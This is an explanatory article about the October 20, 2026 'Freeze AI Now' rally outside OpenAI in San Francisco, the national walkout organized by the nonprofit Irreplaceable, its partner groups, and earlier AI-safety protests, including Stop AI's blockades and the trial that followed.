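# The "Freeze AI Now" Rally Outside OpenAI in San Francisco, October 20, 2026

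## The rally on October 20, 2026

On Tuesday, October 20, 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, about two dozen people rallied outside an OpenAI office in San Francisco. They demanded that AI companies freeze the development of more powerful systems until the public and Congress had set rules for the technology. The rally was part of a national walkout that Irreplaceable, a US nonprofit launched that August, had called for that day in cities and on college campuses.

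OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes the chatbot ChatGPT. By October 2026, its San Francisco headquarters had already drawn several protests that year, including one in March over a contract with the Department of Defense (Local News Matters, 2026). OpenAI is one of the few companies that build frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time and cost too much for most companies to attempt. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's models, but the protesters' demand was mainly about future models.

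People who want to slow or stop AI development ask for different things, and the terms are easy to confuse. A freeze, which the rally demanded, would halt the development of more powerful AI while the public and Congress set rules. A conditional pause is a company's promise to stop developing more powerful models if its main rivals stop too. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development, without necessarily stopping it.

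All three had backers in San Francisco in 2026. In March the protest group Stop the AI Race gathered dozens of people outside Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, then went on to the offices of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the group wanted the companies' chief executives to commit publicly to a conditional pause. Michaël Trazzi, who leads the group, thought a pause would become enforceable once every company had agreed to one. A company that makes such a promise gives up nothing until its rivals make it too, which makes the promise both appealing and weak. The case for pacing came from senior staff at AI and technology companies, who published an open letter in July urging the US government to slow development so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to ABC7 News'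 *AI workers call for industry slowdown after extensive OpenAI security incident* (2026).

The publicity for the October walkout partly blurred the difference between slowing AI development and freezing it. *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable's sign-up page, listed "Freeze AI Now" as its demand. It also included quotations from people in the industry and the Senate, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in September that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models. Amodei was calling for something milder than a freeze, but a visitor could easily leave the page believing that he wanted one.

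It was also somewhat unclear when a freeze would end. The sign-up form for a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), invited people to help organize the walkout and described its demand as a pause until there was a plan for "safety, public oversight, and shared benefits." In San Francisco, the stated purpose was to give the public and Congress time to set guardrails. These could amount to the same thing, though a plan for sharing AI's benefits would go well beyond a safety law.

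### Outside the office

The main record of the San Francisco rally is KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), which the public broadcaster published the same day, with text by Katie DeBenedetti and photographs by Beth LaBerge. DeBenedetti put the crowd at about two dozen. Their signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers." (A data center is a building full of computers that train and run AI models. It uses large amounts of electricity and often water for cooling.)

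Jeremy Ornstein, an organizer with Irreplaceable, led the rally and spoke to the protesters, as did Max Blair, an organizer with Stop the AI Race. Blair's group was one of 18 partners that Irreplaceable had listed on its page by October 14. Stop the AI Race had spent the spring asking company heads for a conditional pause, but in October it backed a demand for a freeze, addressed to Congress. The protesters called on Congress to pass what KQED described as more meaningful regulation of how companies develop AI and how people use it.

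The signs fit that demand to different degrees. "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" objects to who makes the decisions, and closely matches Irreplaceable's own line that the people should determine the future of AI, "not big tech CEOs." The water sign is about a more local issue, what data centers take from the places where companies build them. Neither sign is about human extinction, the danger that dominates the quotations on Irreplaceable's page, including one from an OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao, who wrote in September that AI "might kill everyone." Two signs are limited evidence of what two dozen people believed, but they suggest that the crowd came for several reasons, and that a freeze was a broad enough demand for people with any of those reasons to support.

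The crowd was small by the standards of that year's protests in the city. In July, hundreds of people had met outside OpenAI's headquarters and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), published by the news site Mission Local. The drop in numbers is weak evidence that local interest had faded, because the July march was a single event in one city, while the October organizers were spreading their effort over dozens of places on a working Tuesday.

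The protesters' exact location is uncertain. KQED's text puts the office in the Bayview district, but its headline and photo captions call the site OpenAI's headquarters, which is in Mission Bay, a neighborhood north of Bayview. *There is no ceiling* (Neely, 2026), an article about house prices around the company's offices, reports that the headquarters opened in Mission Bay three years earlier. The July march also started there.

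In March 2026, OpenAI had more than a million square feet of offices in San Francisco, all in Mission Bay, according to *OpenAI’s Bay Area leasing streak nabs Richmond industrial deal* (Malone Méndez, 2026). These included two buildings at 1455 and 1515 Third Street that OpenAI subleased from Uber in 2023, a six-story building at 550 Terry Francois Boulevard, and part of the former Dropbox headquarters.

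So either KQED named the wrong district, or OpenAI opened an office in Bayview between March and October and KQED's captions mistakenly called it the headquarters. The first explanation is more likely because it requires only one mistake in one sentence. The second requires a new office that there was no sign of in the spring's property news, plus errors in both the headline and the captions. If the rally was at the headquarters, the best guess is that it took place at the Third Street buildings, which OpenAI leased in the year Neely gives for its arrival. That guess is based on property reporting, and a photograph showing a street number would be better evidence.

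### The national walkout

KQED put the day's rallies at "50 U.S. cities and college campuses" and mentioned Florida, New York and Los Angeles among the places. The phrase could mean 50 sites in all, or 50 cities and some further number of campuses. Fifty in all is the safer reading, because on October 16 the organizers listed only 22 sites, in 12 states and Washington, DC, on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page. Nineteen were campuses and three were "community walkouts," in Leesburg, Georgia; New Orleans; and Portland, Maine. Every entry was marked "Details coming soon," and none was in California, New York or Florida. The organizers were still inviting people to host new walkouts, so growth from 22 to about 50 in four days is believable. The figure of 50 probably came from the organizers as well, since no newsroom could have checked that many sites in an afternoon. The total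 also depends on whether rallies or campuses are counted, since students from seven Boston-area colleges planned to meet at one rally.

Turnout is less certain than the number of places. Dozens of students walked out at the State University of New York's Purchase campus, north of New York City, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026), and students at Fordham University walked out too. Only Purchase and San Francisco, which drew two dozen people, have even a rough count. If each of 50 sites drew between two dozen and five dozen people, the national total would be between 1,200 and 3,000. This guess, based on two sites, could be too high, because reporters tend to go where there is a crowd, or too low, because a joint rally in a big city might have drawn several times as many people as a single campus. Twelve days earlier, a walkout against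 sexual violence took place at more than 200 campuses and drew hundreds of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, alone, according to the Daily Bruin's *Hundreds of UCLA students participate in national walkout against sexual violence* (2026). That protest followed national attention to an alleged gang rape at Cornell University. The AI walkout, which had no single case behind it, was much smaller even by the organizers' count.

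At colleges, "walkout" had its ordinary meaning of students leaving class at an agreed time and gathering somewhere visible. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported two days beforehand that students from Harvard, MIT, Tufts, Wellesley and three other institutions would leave class and join professors, workers and other residents outside the Massachusetts State House from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m. The Massachusetts AI Action Network, a local group, sponsored the rally, where speakers were to cover jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety. The plan seems to have come together late. The MIT workshop that recruited organizers took place on October 13, and Harvard and Tufts were not yet on Irreplaceable's list on October 16.

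Leaving class also fit the students' concerns. Ryan Dolinsky, a senior at Purchase who studies mathematics, computer science and social sciences, told News 12 about the fear that AI will take over coding and other entry-level jobs that graduates might have taken. Zoe Marks, another senior, said fellow students can no longer write a basic essay without AI. Quincy Aust, a freshman at Fordham, called AI dangerous and unregulated. These complaints are about systems that students and employers already have, and it is not obvious how much halting more powerful models would help.

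The people at the San Francisco rally were Bay Area activists from outside OpenAI, and the two speakers in KQED's photographs belonged to advocacy groups. KQED's captions place the rally "during a walkout," but there is no sign that OpenAI employees left work to join it. It was a street rally on the date of a walkout, much like the community gatherings that Irreplaceable had listed in Leesburg, New Orleans and Portland. The organizers had always used the word "walkout" loosely. Their page said "they walked out in 1982" of the nuclear freeze demonstration held on Saturday, June 12 of that year, which it held up as an example. By the page's count, a million people filled Central Park in New York that day.

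## The groups behind the rally

Irreplaceable, the group that called the walkout, launched in August 2026 to turn public unease about AI into federal law. KQED described its founders as "several climate activists, leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions," which could mean that unions helped found the group or only that union leaders did.

In the job ad *Operations Director / Manager* (2026), an unnamed "AI advocacy organization" planning a late-summer launch sought someone to build its finance, legal and staffing systems. The employer was almost certainly Irreplaceable, because the ad and Irreplaceable's home page use identical words about preventing "AI systems that pose existential risks to humans and the planet." The ad described the team as "veterans of" the climate movement, civil rights organizations, national labor unions and progressive election campaigns.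 Team members may have left their union jobs years ago, so the description doesn't show that any union helped found the group.

Jeremy Ornstein, who led the San Francisco rally, probably came from the climate movement too. In *Jeremy Ornstein on the Sunrise Movement, Student Activism, and Climate Justice*, Whitten interviewed a classmate of that name for the Harvard radio station WHRB about organizing for Sunrise, a youth-run climate group. They may be different people, but the name is uncommon and Sunrise was a partner in the walkout.

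### Money and origins

Irreplaceable calls itself "a people-powered movement" and takes donations through ActBlue, a payment platform for Democratic candidates and progressive groups. But small donations can't have paid for the group's start, because it was hiring before the public had heard of it, and its operations job paid $130,000 to $170,000.

The ad also mentions two legal entities, a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4), which are types of organization named after sections of the US tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity that can receive tax-deductible donations, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not back candidates. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some election work. Neither usually has to publish its donors' names, so the public may never learn who funded Irreplaceable's first months.

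An earlier job ad may show how the group began. In May 2026, an employer listed as New Grassroots AI Org posted an ad titled *Executive Director*, seeking a "founding leader" at $250,000 to $300,000 a year. It described itself as left-of-center and already funded, with unnamed "serious backers." It had split off from Humans First, a bipartisan effort that it said had become "the conservative arm" of the same fight. It wanted to protect Americans' freedoms, spread the benefits of AI to everyone and prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. It aimed to win federal legislation by 2030.

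On its careers page, Irreplaceable lists the same three goals as New Grassroots AI Org in the same order, and its plan has the same 2030 deadline. New Grassroots AI Org was probably a placeholder name for Irreplaceable. The match is not conclusive, because many advocacy groups want similar things from Congress and 2030 is a round number.

If the two are the same, Irreplaceable had money, a board and a deadline before it had a leader, and at least some of the people KQED called founders joined a project that others had already funded. It would also mean that the group chose to position itself on the left and let Humans First recruit conservatives.

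### A say, a stake and a slowdown

Irreplaceable has three aims. "A say" means that ordinary Americans, rather than companies, should decide how and where AI gets used. "A stake" means an economy that works for everyone rather than for AI companies and their executives. "A slowdown" means preventing the development of AI systems that pose existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

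Irreplaceable's aim goes further than the word "slowdown" suggests. A slowdown usually means building the same systems later, but Irreplaceable wants some systems never to be built, including superintelligence, according to its careers page. The temporary freeze it demanded in October goes further than a slowdown but not as far as a permanent ban.

Irreplaceable does not oppose AI as such. It wants AI that "expands our creativity, speeds up science, and benefits all of us." Its complaints are about lost jobs, children's safety, rising electricity bills, the power of a few executives and the danger to human survival. The group has not yet said how the public would get a say and a stake in AI, such as by voting on its uses or owning shares in the companies.

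### The plan to 2030

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* leaves much of that detail to a coalition that the group hopes to assemble in 2027. In 2026, the group plans to build a base by reaching people who are already angry about data centers, electric bills, layoffs and AI's effects on their children. It wants to recruit "millions" of them.

The coalition would agree in 2027 on what to ask of the federal government. Irreplaceable hopes it will include unions and consumer, child-safety and climate groups, as well as parents, nurses, teachers and faith leaders. In 2028, a presidential election year, the coalition would press every politician to endorse the say, the stake and the slowdown in return for the movement's support.

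Then, in 2029, Irreplaceable would push a new president and Congress to act within the first hundred days. Members of Congress who helped would have a movement's support, while those who sided with the AI companies would face "hundreds of angry people at every town hall." The plan's last step is to have binding regulations enacted by January 1, 2030, including a "legal wall" against AI that puts people and the planet at risk.

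The last steps leave very little time. The next president takes office on January 20, 2029, so the first hundred days end in late April. If Congress passed a law by then, federal agencies would have about eight months to turn it into binding rules, and a single major regulation often takes them longer than that. Congress could save time by writing the limits into the law itself. The plan doesn't specify which route Irreplaceable prefers.

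The plan's deadline is more than three years away, an odd match for the slogan "Freeze AI Now." The plan dates from around the August launch and does not mention a freeze or explain how the deadline fits with the slogan.

The organization had planned to spend 2026 recruiting, and it most likely changed that plan because of events in September. The quotations on the walkout page all date from September 3 to September 14, when senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly describing AI as a danger to humanity. In the same weeks, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily, which gave the organization something specific to ask of Congress.

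The slogan is what Irreplaceable wants, and the 2030 deadline in its plan is its estimate of when it could win, so the two are compatible. But if the campaign's warnings are right, waiting until 2030 for binding rules would mean accepting years of the danger that the rules are supposed to prevent. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher quoted on the walkout page, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

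### The walkout's partners

The October campaign also had partners a year before the plan called for a coalition. Irreplaceable listed 18 of them on October 14 and had added four more by October 16.

| Main concern | Listed on October 14 | Added by October 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | National Nurses United | None |
| Climate and water | Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, Climate Defenders | Campus Climate Network |
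| Consumer, civic and community issues | Public Citizen, Women's March, UltraViolet, 18 Million Rising, Make the Road States, Popular Democracy in Action, Schools Drop ICE, Everyday People | New York Communities for Change, Center for Organizing |
| Youth politics | Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow, Blue Future | Generation Common Good |
| Existential risk | Evitable, Humans in Control, Stop the AI Race | None |

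Some of these groups could go in more than one row. Sunrise and the Campus Climate Network, for example, work on climate and organize young people. The placements of Everyday People, Generation Common Good and the Center for Organizing are guesses based on little more than their names.

Only three of the 22 partners are mainly concerned with existential risk, however one sorts them. The largest set is the consumer, civic and community groups, which range from Public Citizen, the consumer watchdog that Ralph Nader founded, to Make the Road States, which organizes immigrant and working-class communities. National Nurses United is the only union, a small labor presence given how much of the campaign is about jobs. No partner is recognizably a teachers' union or a religious body, although the plan relies on both teachers and faith leaders.

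Irreplaceable worded the campaign's complaint to suit this range of groups. Its walkout page lists what supporters refuse to sacrifice to the companies' profits: "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives." Careers matter to the nurses' union and to students about to look for work. Backyards matter to people living near data centers, and privacy matters to groups that work with immigrants and worry about surveillance. Evitable, Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race joined because of the danger to lives.

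The page does not describe what a partner had to do. A group might have lent staff, emailed its members or simply agreed to the use of its name, so the list is not evidence of who was outside OpenAI's office. Irreplaceable and Stop the AI Race are the only groups known to have had people there.

### Stop the AI Race and similarly named groups

Michaël Trazzi, who makes films and interviews about AI, leads Stop the AI Race. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office and asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to commit publicly to a conditional pause. Stop the AI Race was still asking companies for the same commitment at its march in March 2026.

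By summer, people promoting protests at the companies' offices were making a broader appeal. *you should come to the ai protest* (2026) urged readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety, to join the July 11 march even if they worked at one of the companies it was aimed at. The post left the debate about whether, how and when to pause to other posts. It shows that people could feel welcome without backing a conditional pause, though it was one supporter's invitation and not the march's official platform.

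*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people gathered in September outside Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, to express disapproval of AI. Salesforce mostly sells software to businesses and is not one of the main companies racing to build frontier models, so a promise from it to pause would have had little effect.

The freeze was a larger change for Stop the AI Race because it shifted the decision from the companies to Congress. One company's refusal can prevent a conditional pause, but Congress could impose a freeze on US companies without their agreement. The group could keep asking companies for promises while asking Congress for a law.

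Several groups with similar names are easy to confuse with Stop the AI Race. PauseAI, founded in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, wants an international pause on frontier AI until developers can show that it is safe. Longterm Wiki's *Pause AI* describes it as working mainly through protests and lobbying. Its proposals include testing before release, legal liability for harm, and thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. The wiki reports no documented policy victories for PauseAI, despite roughly 70 percent support in US polls, though this is a harsh test for a group asking for something no government has done. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded, is a separate organization that campaigns for a pause in the United States.

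Stop AI is the easiest group to mistake for Stop the AI Race. They have similar names, both protest in San Francisco, and each has had a leading figure on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, who helped found Stop AI, fasted outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025, at about the same time as Trazzi's strike in London. According to UnHerd, Reichstadter had a background in climate and other activism, and in 2022 he chained himself to a security fence to protest the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. Stop AI has also used civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. The July march, by contrast, was to be legal and nonviolent, with a police escort the whole way, according to the invitation.

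Confusing Stop AI with PauseAI could damage a group's reputation. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, OpenAI once locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist whom reports described as a senior member of Stop AI. Both groups condemned violence. Stop AI, PauseAI and PauseAI US were not on Irreplaceable's partner list on October 14 or October 16.

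### What the partners gain and where they disagree

Irreplaceable took its slogan and much of its strategy from the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. A month before the walkout, *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) urged opponents of the AI companies to learn from that movement. The freeze movement began in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg thought that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because the arguments were too technical, and that a simple demand would attract them.

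Early results supported that view. In 1980 local activists put a nuclear weapons freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. Ronald Reagan carried those districts, but 59 percent of voters there approved the freeze. The movement eventually brought together labor unions, balanced-budget hawks, retired admirals, and Hollywood celebrities.

The partners in the AI walkout stood to gain different things. Irreplaceable was too new to have organizers in dozens of places, but some of its partners already had them. Common Dreams reported that in August, Sunrise was backing "Dump Big Tech," a campaign with actions in more than 20 states. AI offered climate activists a cause with momentum. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) found that they were drawing new energy from local fights against data centers while progress on climate policy stalled. One organizer's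 group chat for data center opponents had grown to about 350 members in 40 states.

AI safety groups needed supporters most of all. Their movement had mostly worked behind the scenes, and Transformer reported that activists disagreed about whether to seek broad public appeal as the climate movement had. They joined a coalition with nurses, students and climate groups, betting that broader support was worth losing some focus.

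The coalition is still narrower than the nuclear freeze coalition it imitates. Religious groups were the freeze's most important backers, according to the historian Henry Maar, whose work Lovely draws on, but none is visible among the October partners. The partners also disagree about party politics. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026 and Jon Warnow took over in August, describes itself as cross-partisan and wants AI safeguards to be a major issue in the 2028 election. The Sunrise Movement wants to "force Donald Trump out of power." A Republican worried about AI could join Humans in Control but refuse to march with Sunrise. A wider alliance is possible, since Yoder found that opposition to data centers had drawn far more bipartisan support than the Green New Deal, the climate and jobs program that Sunrise championed.

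The partners also differ over how far a US law could solve the problem. Irreplaceable's plan deals only with Congress and federal rules, while Humans in Control ultimately wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Forsberg's nuclear freeze applied to both superpowers from the start, which she regarded as one of its strengths. A US law could be a step toward an international agreement, but people who fear human extinction would have reason to keep campaigning after the law passed.

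Another difficulty is how to treat people inside the companies. On its home page, Irreplaceable claims that tech executives admit they are building a "doomsday machine" and do not care. Yet on its walkout page, it quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying that losing control of the future to AI is something "we must avoid." That quotation is poor evidence of indifference, even if one thinks Altman insincere. The accusation is also awkward for Stop the AI Race, whose original strategy depended on persuading chief executives to make a promise and keep it.

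The most serious split could come over a compromise. Aru Shiney-Ajay, Sunrise's executive director, complained in August that tech billionaires were building unpopular data centers, taking people's jobs and polluting the planet. Congress could address part of that complaint by requiring data centers to use clean power and pay for their own electricity lines, without restricting AI models. Some climate and community groups might accept such a law as a victory, but it would give Humans in Control almost nothing, because a data center that runs on clean power can still train a superintelligence. A strict freeze on new models, by contrast, would address the fear of losing control but leave existing data centers running and employers free to replace workers with the AI they already have.

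## Earlier protests at OpenAI's offices

Activists had been protesting at OpenAI's San Francisco offices for more than two and a half years before the freeze rally. On February 12, 2024, PauseAI US and Sam Kirchner, an activist who then organized under the name No AGI, held a protest there against military uses of AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI systems "generally smarter than humans.") A month earlier, OpenAI had removed a ban on military uses from its rules for customers. PauseAI US later said it had done most of the organizing, but did not give a turnout figure.

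On Monday, May 13, 2024, KQED counted about a dozen PauseAI protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters. They wanted a pause on models more powerful than those behind ChatGPT, but did not oppose routine AI products. PauseAI timed the protest for the week before a government summit on AI in Seoul, where its founder, Joep Meindertsma, wanted countries to start work on a treaty. Some signs were aimed at OpenAI's engineers, including "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience." OpenAI announced a more advanced model on the day of the protest and did not respond to KQED's request for comment.

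### The blockades and the trial

Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to break the law in protest, which PauseAI forbids, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said she "kicked them out" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

From October 2024 to February 2025, Stop AI members repeatedly blocked OpenAI's doors and demanded that the government shut down the company's AGI work. Some already faced charges when they returned on Saturday, February 22, 2025. Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of the front doors on Third Street, and the group sat down in front. OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved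 a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so police cited them and cut the chain. KQED reported that the offices were closed that day, so the blockade can't have disrupted much work.

Some of Stop AI's actions were legal. That July, the group announced a peaceful two-hour protest outside the same offices on a Friday afternoon (Stop AI, 2025).

Prosecutors brought misdemeanor charges against Reichstadter, Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years. All three admitted blocking the doors, but they wanted a trial so they could put the danger of human extinction before what Stop AI called "a jury of normal people." In November 2025 a member of their defense team walked onstage during a public interview with Sam Altman and served him with a subpoena to testify. The court quashed the subpoena in December.

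Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defense that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. The defense is hard to win because a defendant generally has to show that the danger was immediate and that there was no adequate legal way to prevent it. Kaufmyn believed that AI could cause human extinction within one to three years, which is soon but not as immediate as a fire. She would also have had difficulty explaining how sitting at the door of a closed office would prevent extinction when protesting on the sidewalk would not.

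Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, but the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on June 9, 2026. Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues, according to Mishaan.

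The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, plus fines and fees she could work off with 128 hours of community service. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Mishaan planned to challenge that order. Kaufmyn's jail term began on August 14.

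Kaufmyn was probably the first person sentenced to jail for protesting the development of AI, and *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) describes her that way. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, which includes a statement she recorded in jail, introduces her as probably the first person jailed for such a protest. However, Reichstadter had been in the same jail in December 2025, after police arrested him outside OpenAI for allegedly violating an order to stay away.

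### The protests of 2026

On the evening of March 3, 2026, supporters of QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, picketed OpenAI's headquarters over its new contract with the Pentagon. Local News Matters described "a crowd" but gave no number. Security guards kept the protesters off OpenAI's property, so they chalked slogans such as "No killer robots" on the sidewalk.

Stop the AI Race held its first San Francisco march on Saturday, March 21. Campbell reported dozens of people, but Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported nearly 200, including academics, former employees of AI companies, and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT. Stop AI also took part, so the march brought together groups that had split over breaking the law.

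Three weeks later, on April 10, someone tried to firebomb Altman's San Francisco home. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to shatter its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. OpenAI had already told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors once before, on November 21, 2025, after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to go to its offices and "murder people," as Goldman reported. Stop AI said that he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its funds, and that it had expelled him and informed the police. He then disappeared. PauseAI US condemned the threat. In April, PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Altman's home and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had, however, posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. On Stop AI's forum, he had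 asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. The group said yes, and by its account he stopped posting.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the existence of peaceful groups, and warned that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Two cases can't settle the disagreement, but Stop AI's members reported one of their own founders to the police, which counts in the group's favor.

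The violence probably made later organizers more careful, though it's hard to say how much. PauseAI US was already strict before the attack. By November 2025, its volunteers had to sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law, its organizers turned away signs with images such as blood, and one volunteer at each protest checked that nobody was blocking the sidewalk. Supporters of the July march promised a police escort, which is the clearest sign of caution after the attack, but a large march through city streets might well have had one anyway. Stop the AI Race invited people to bring their families and dogs.

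The group originally planned that march for June 27 but held it on Saturday, July 11, again asking for a conditional pause. The next protests at OpenAI's offices were outside San Francisco. On August 10, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office, in a protest by the Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT. One sign read "OpenAI bought my Senator." Police ended the occupation after two hours and arrested 13 people for unlawful entry (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). That Friday, protesters in hot pink "AI agent" vests carried balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI" (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*).

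Stop the AI Race rallied outside the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco on September 17. On September 29, three weeks before the freeze rally, people protested at DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers.

### How many people marched in July?

Published estimates of attendance on July 11 ranged from more than 100 to about 400, and Hunter wrote "hundreds." "More than 100" is a minimum that a reporter can give without counting everyone, so it is consistent with the higher estimates. "Hundreds" normally means at least 200. If all of the estimates were honest, the true number was probably between 200 and 400.

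A crowd count also depends on when and where it is made. The marchers crossed the Fourth Street bridge on their way from OpenAI to Anthropic. People join a march late or leave early, so a count at OpenAI's doors could differ from one at the bridge.

The protests probably grew between March and July, because both the low and high estimates of attendance rose. The low estimates went from dozens to more than 100, and the high ones from about 200 to about 400. Comparing the high estimate for March with the low one for July would suggest that attendance fell by half, but that comparison mixes two kinds of estimate.

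### Comparing a Tuesday with a Saturday

The turnout on October 20 was poor compared with July's march, but quite ordinary for a working day.

| Date | Protest | Turnout | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, May 13, 2024 | PauseAI at OpenAI | About a dozen | KQED |
| Saturday, March 21, 2026 | Stop the AI Race march | Dozens to nearly 200 | Campbell; Tech Newsday |
| Saturday, July 11, 2026 | Stop the AI Race march | Hundreds | Hunter |
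| Monday, August 10, 2026 | Sit-in at OpenAI's Washington office | More than 30 | Wilkins |
| Thursday, September 17, 2026 | Stop the AI Race at Dreamforce | About two dozen | Torrez |
| Tuesday, October 20, 2026 | Freeze rally at OpenAI | About two dozen | KQED |

None of the weekday protests in the table drew many more than 30 people. Stop AI's press conferences at City Hall, before Kaufmyn's trial and after her sentencing, drew about 20 each. Together, San Francisco's AI protest groups seem able to bring out 20 to 25 people on a working day, though these numbers don't support a precise estimate for any single group.

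Stop the AI Race had planned the July march since at least June, while San Francisco was not on Irreplaceable's public list of walkouts four days before the October rally. The demands also differed. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, praised the precision of July's demand for a conditional pause and would not have joined a march against AI in general. Irreplaceable's demand for a freeze was also specific, but the group combined it with complaints about jobs, privacy and data centers, which may have put off people like Sloan while attracting others.

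July 11 alone is not a fair comparison for October 20. The walkout's national total was probably well above July's turnout, although many of those people only had to leave class. September's Dreamforce rally is the closest match for local strength, with the same turnout. The November 14 march, also on a Saturday, is a better comparison for July.

The turnout can also be read less favorably. San Francisco is the center of the AI industry, and two organizations had speakers at the October rally. If a national day of action drew no more people there than an ordinary Thursday protest, Irreplaceable's publicity had probably not yet reached far beyond the city's usual activists.

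### Rallies, civil disobedience and appeals to employees

The legal rallies were meant to persuade governments, in May 2024, and chief executives, in March and July 2026, to stop or slow development. Their results are hard to establish. Before the July march, Stop the AI Race pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January, four months after the group's protest outside DeepMind, that he would be open to a conditional pause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. The protest may be part of the reason they were asked, but neither remark was the firm public promise that the group wanted.

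For OpenAI, the organizers cited a commitment in the company's charter to stop competing if another lab was closer to AGI. OpenAI published the charter in 2018, so the protests did not prompt that commitment. OpenAI also announced extra safeguards in its Pentagon contract the day before the March picket, so the picket could not have caused that change, though the wider backlash might have.

Civil disobedience had a more direct aim. Kirchner said through a bullhorn that the group would put "our bodies on the line" to try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI. The blockades failed to do that, but they did bring attention, much of it because protesters were punished. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came to the press conference before the trial in response to Stop AI's emailed release. Once Kaufmyn was in jail, Democracy Now! broadcast her statement, and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor,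 complained publicly that she had gone to jail while AI executives had not.

Holdo, a political scientist at Lund University, defends this kind of protest, drawing on Clarissa Hayward's argument that disruption forces people to confront injustices they have reasons to ignore. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, took the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end." Holdo and Jenkins are partly addressing different questions. The case was about blocking a door, not about criticizing AI, since Kaufmyn could have kept protesting legally a few feet away. But Holdo argues that people find it easy to walk past a protest on the sidewalk.

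Unlike passersby, the jurors could not ignore the protest, and Kaufmyn said their verdict "really made me disappointed in humans." She may have read too much into it, since a juror could share her fear of AI and still find that she broke the law. By the time of her sentencing, she and other organizers were shifting their focus from AI executives to City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies." San Francisco's supervisors have far less power to do that than Congress, but the organizers had begun appealing to lawmakers, as the freeze rally later would.

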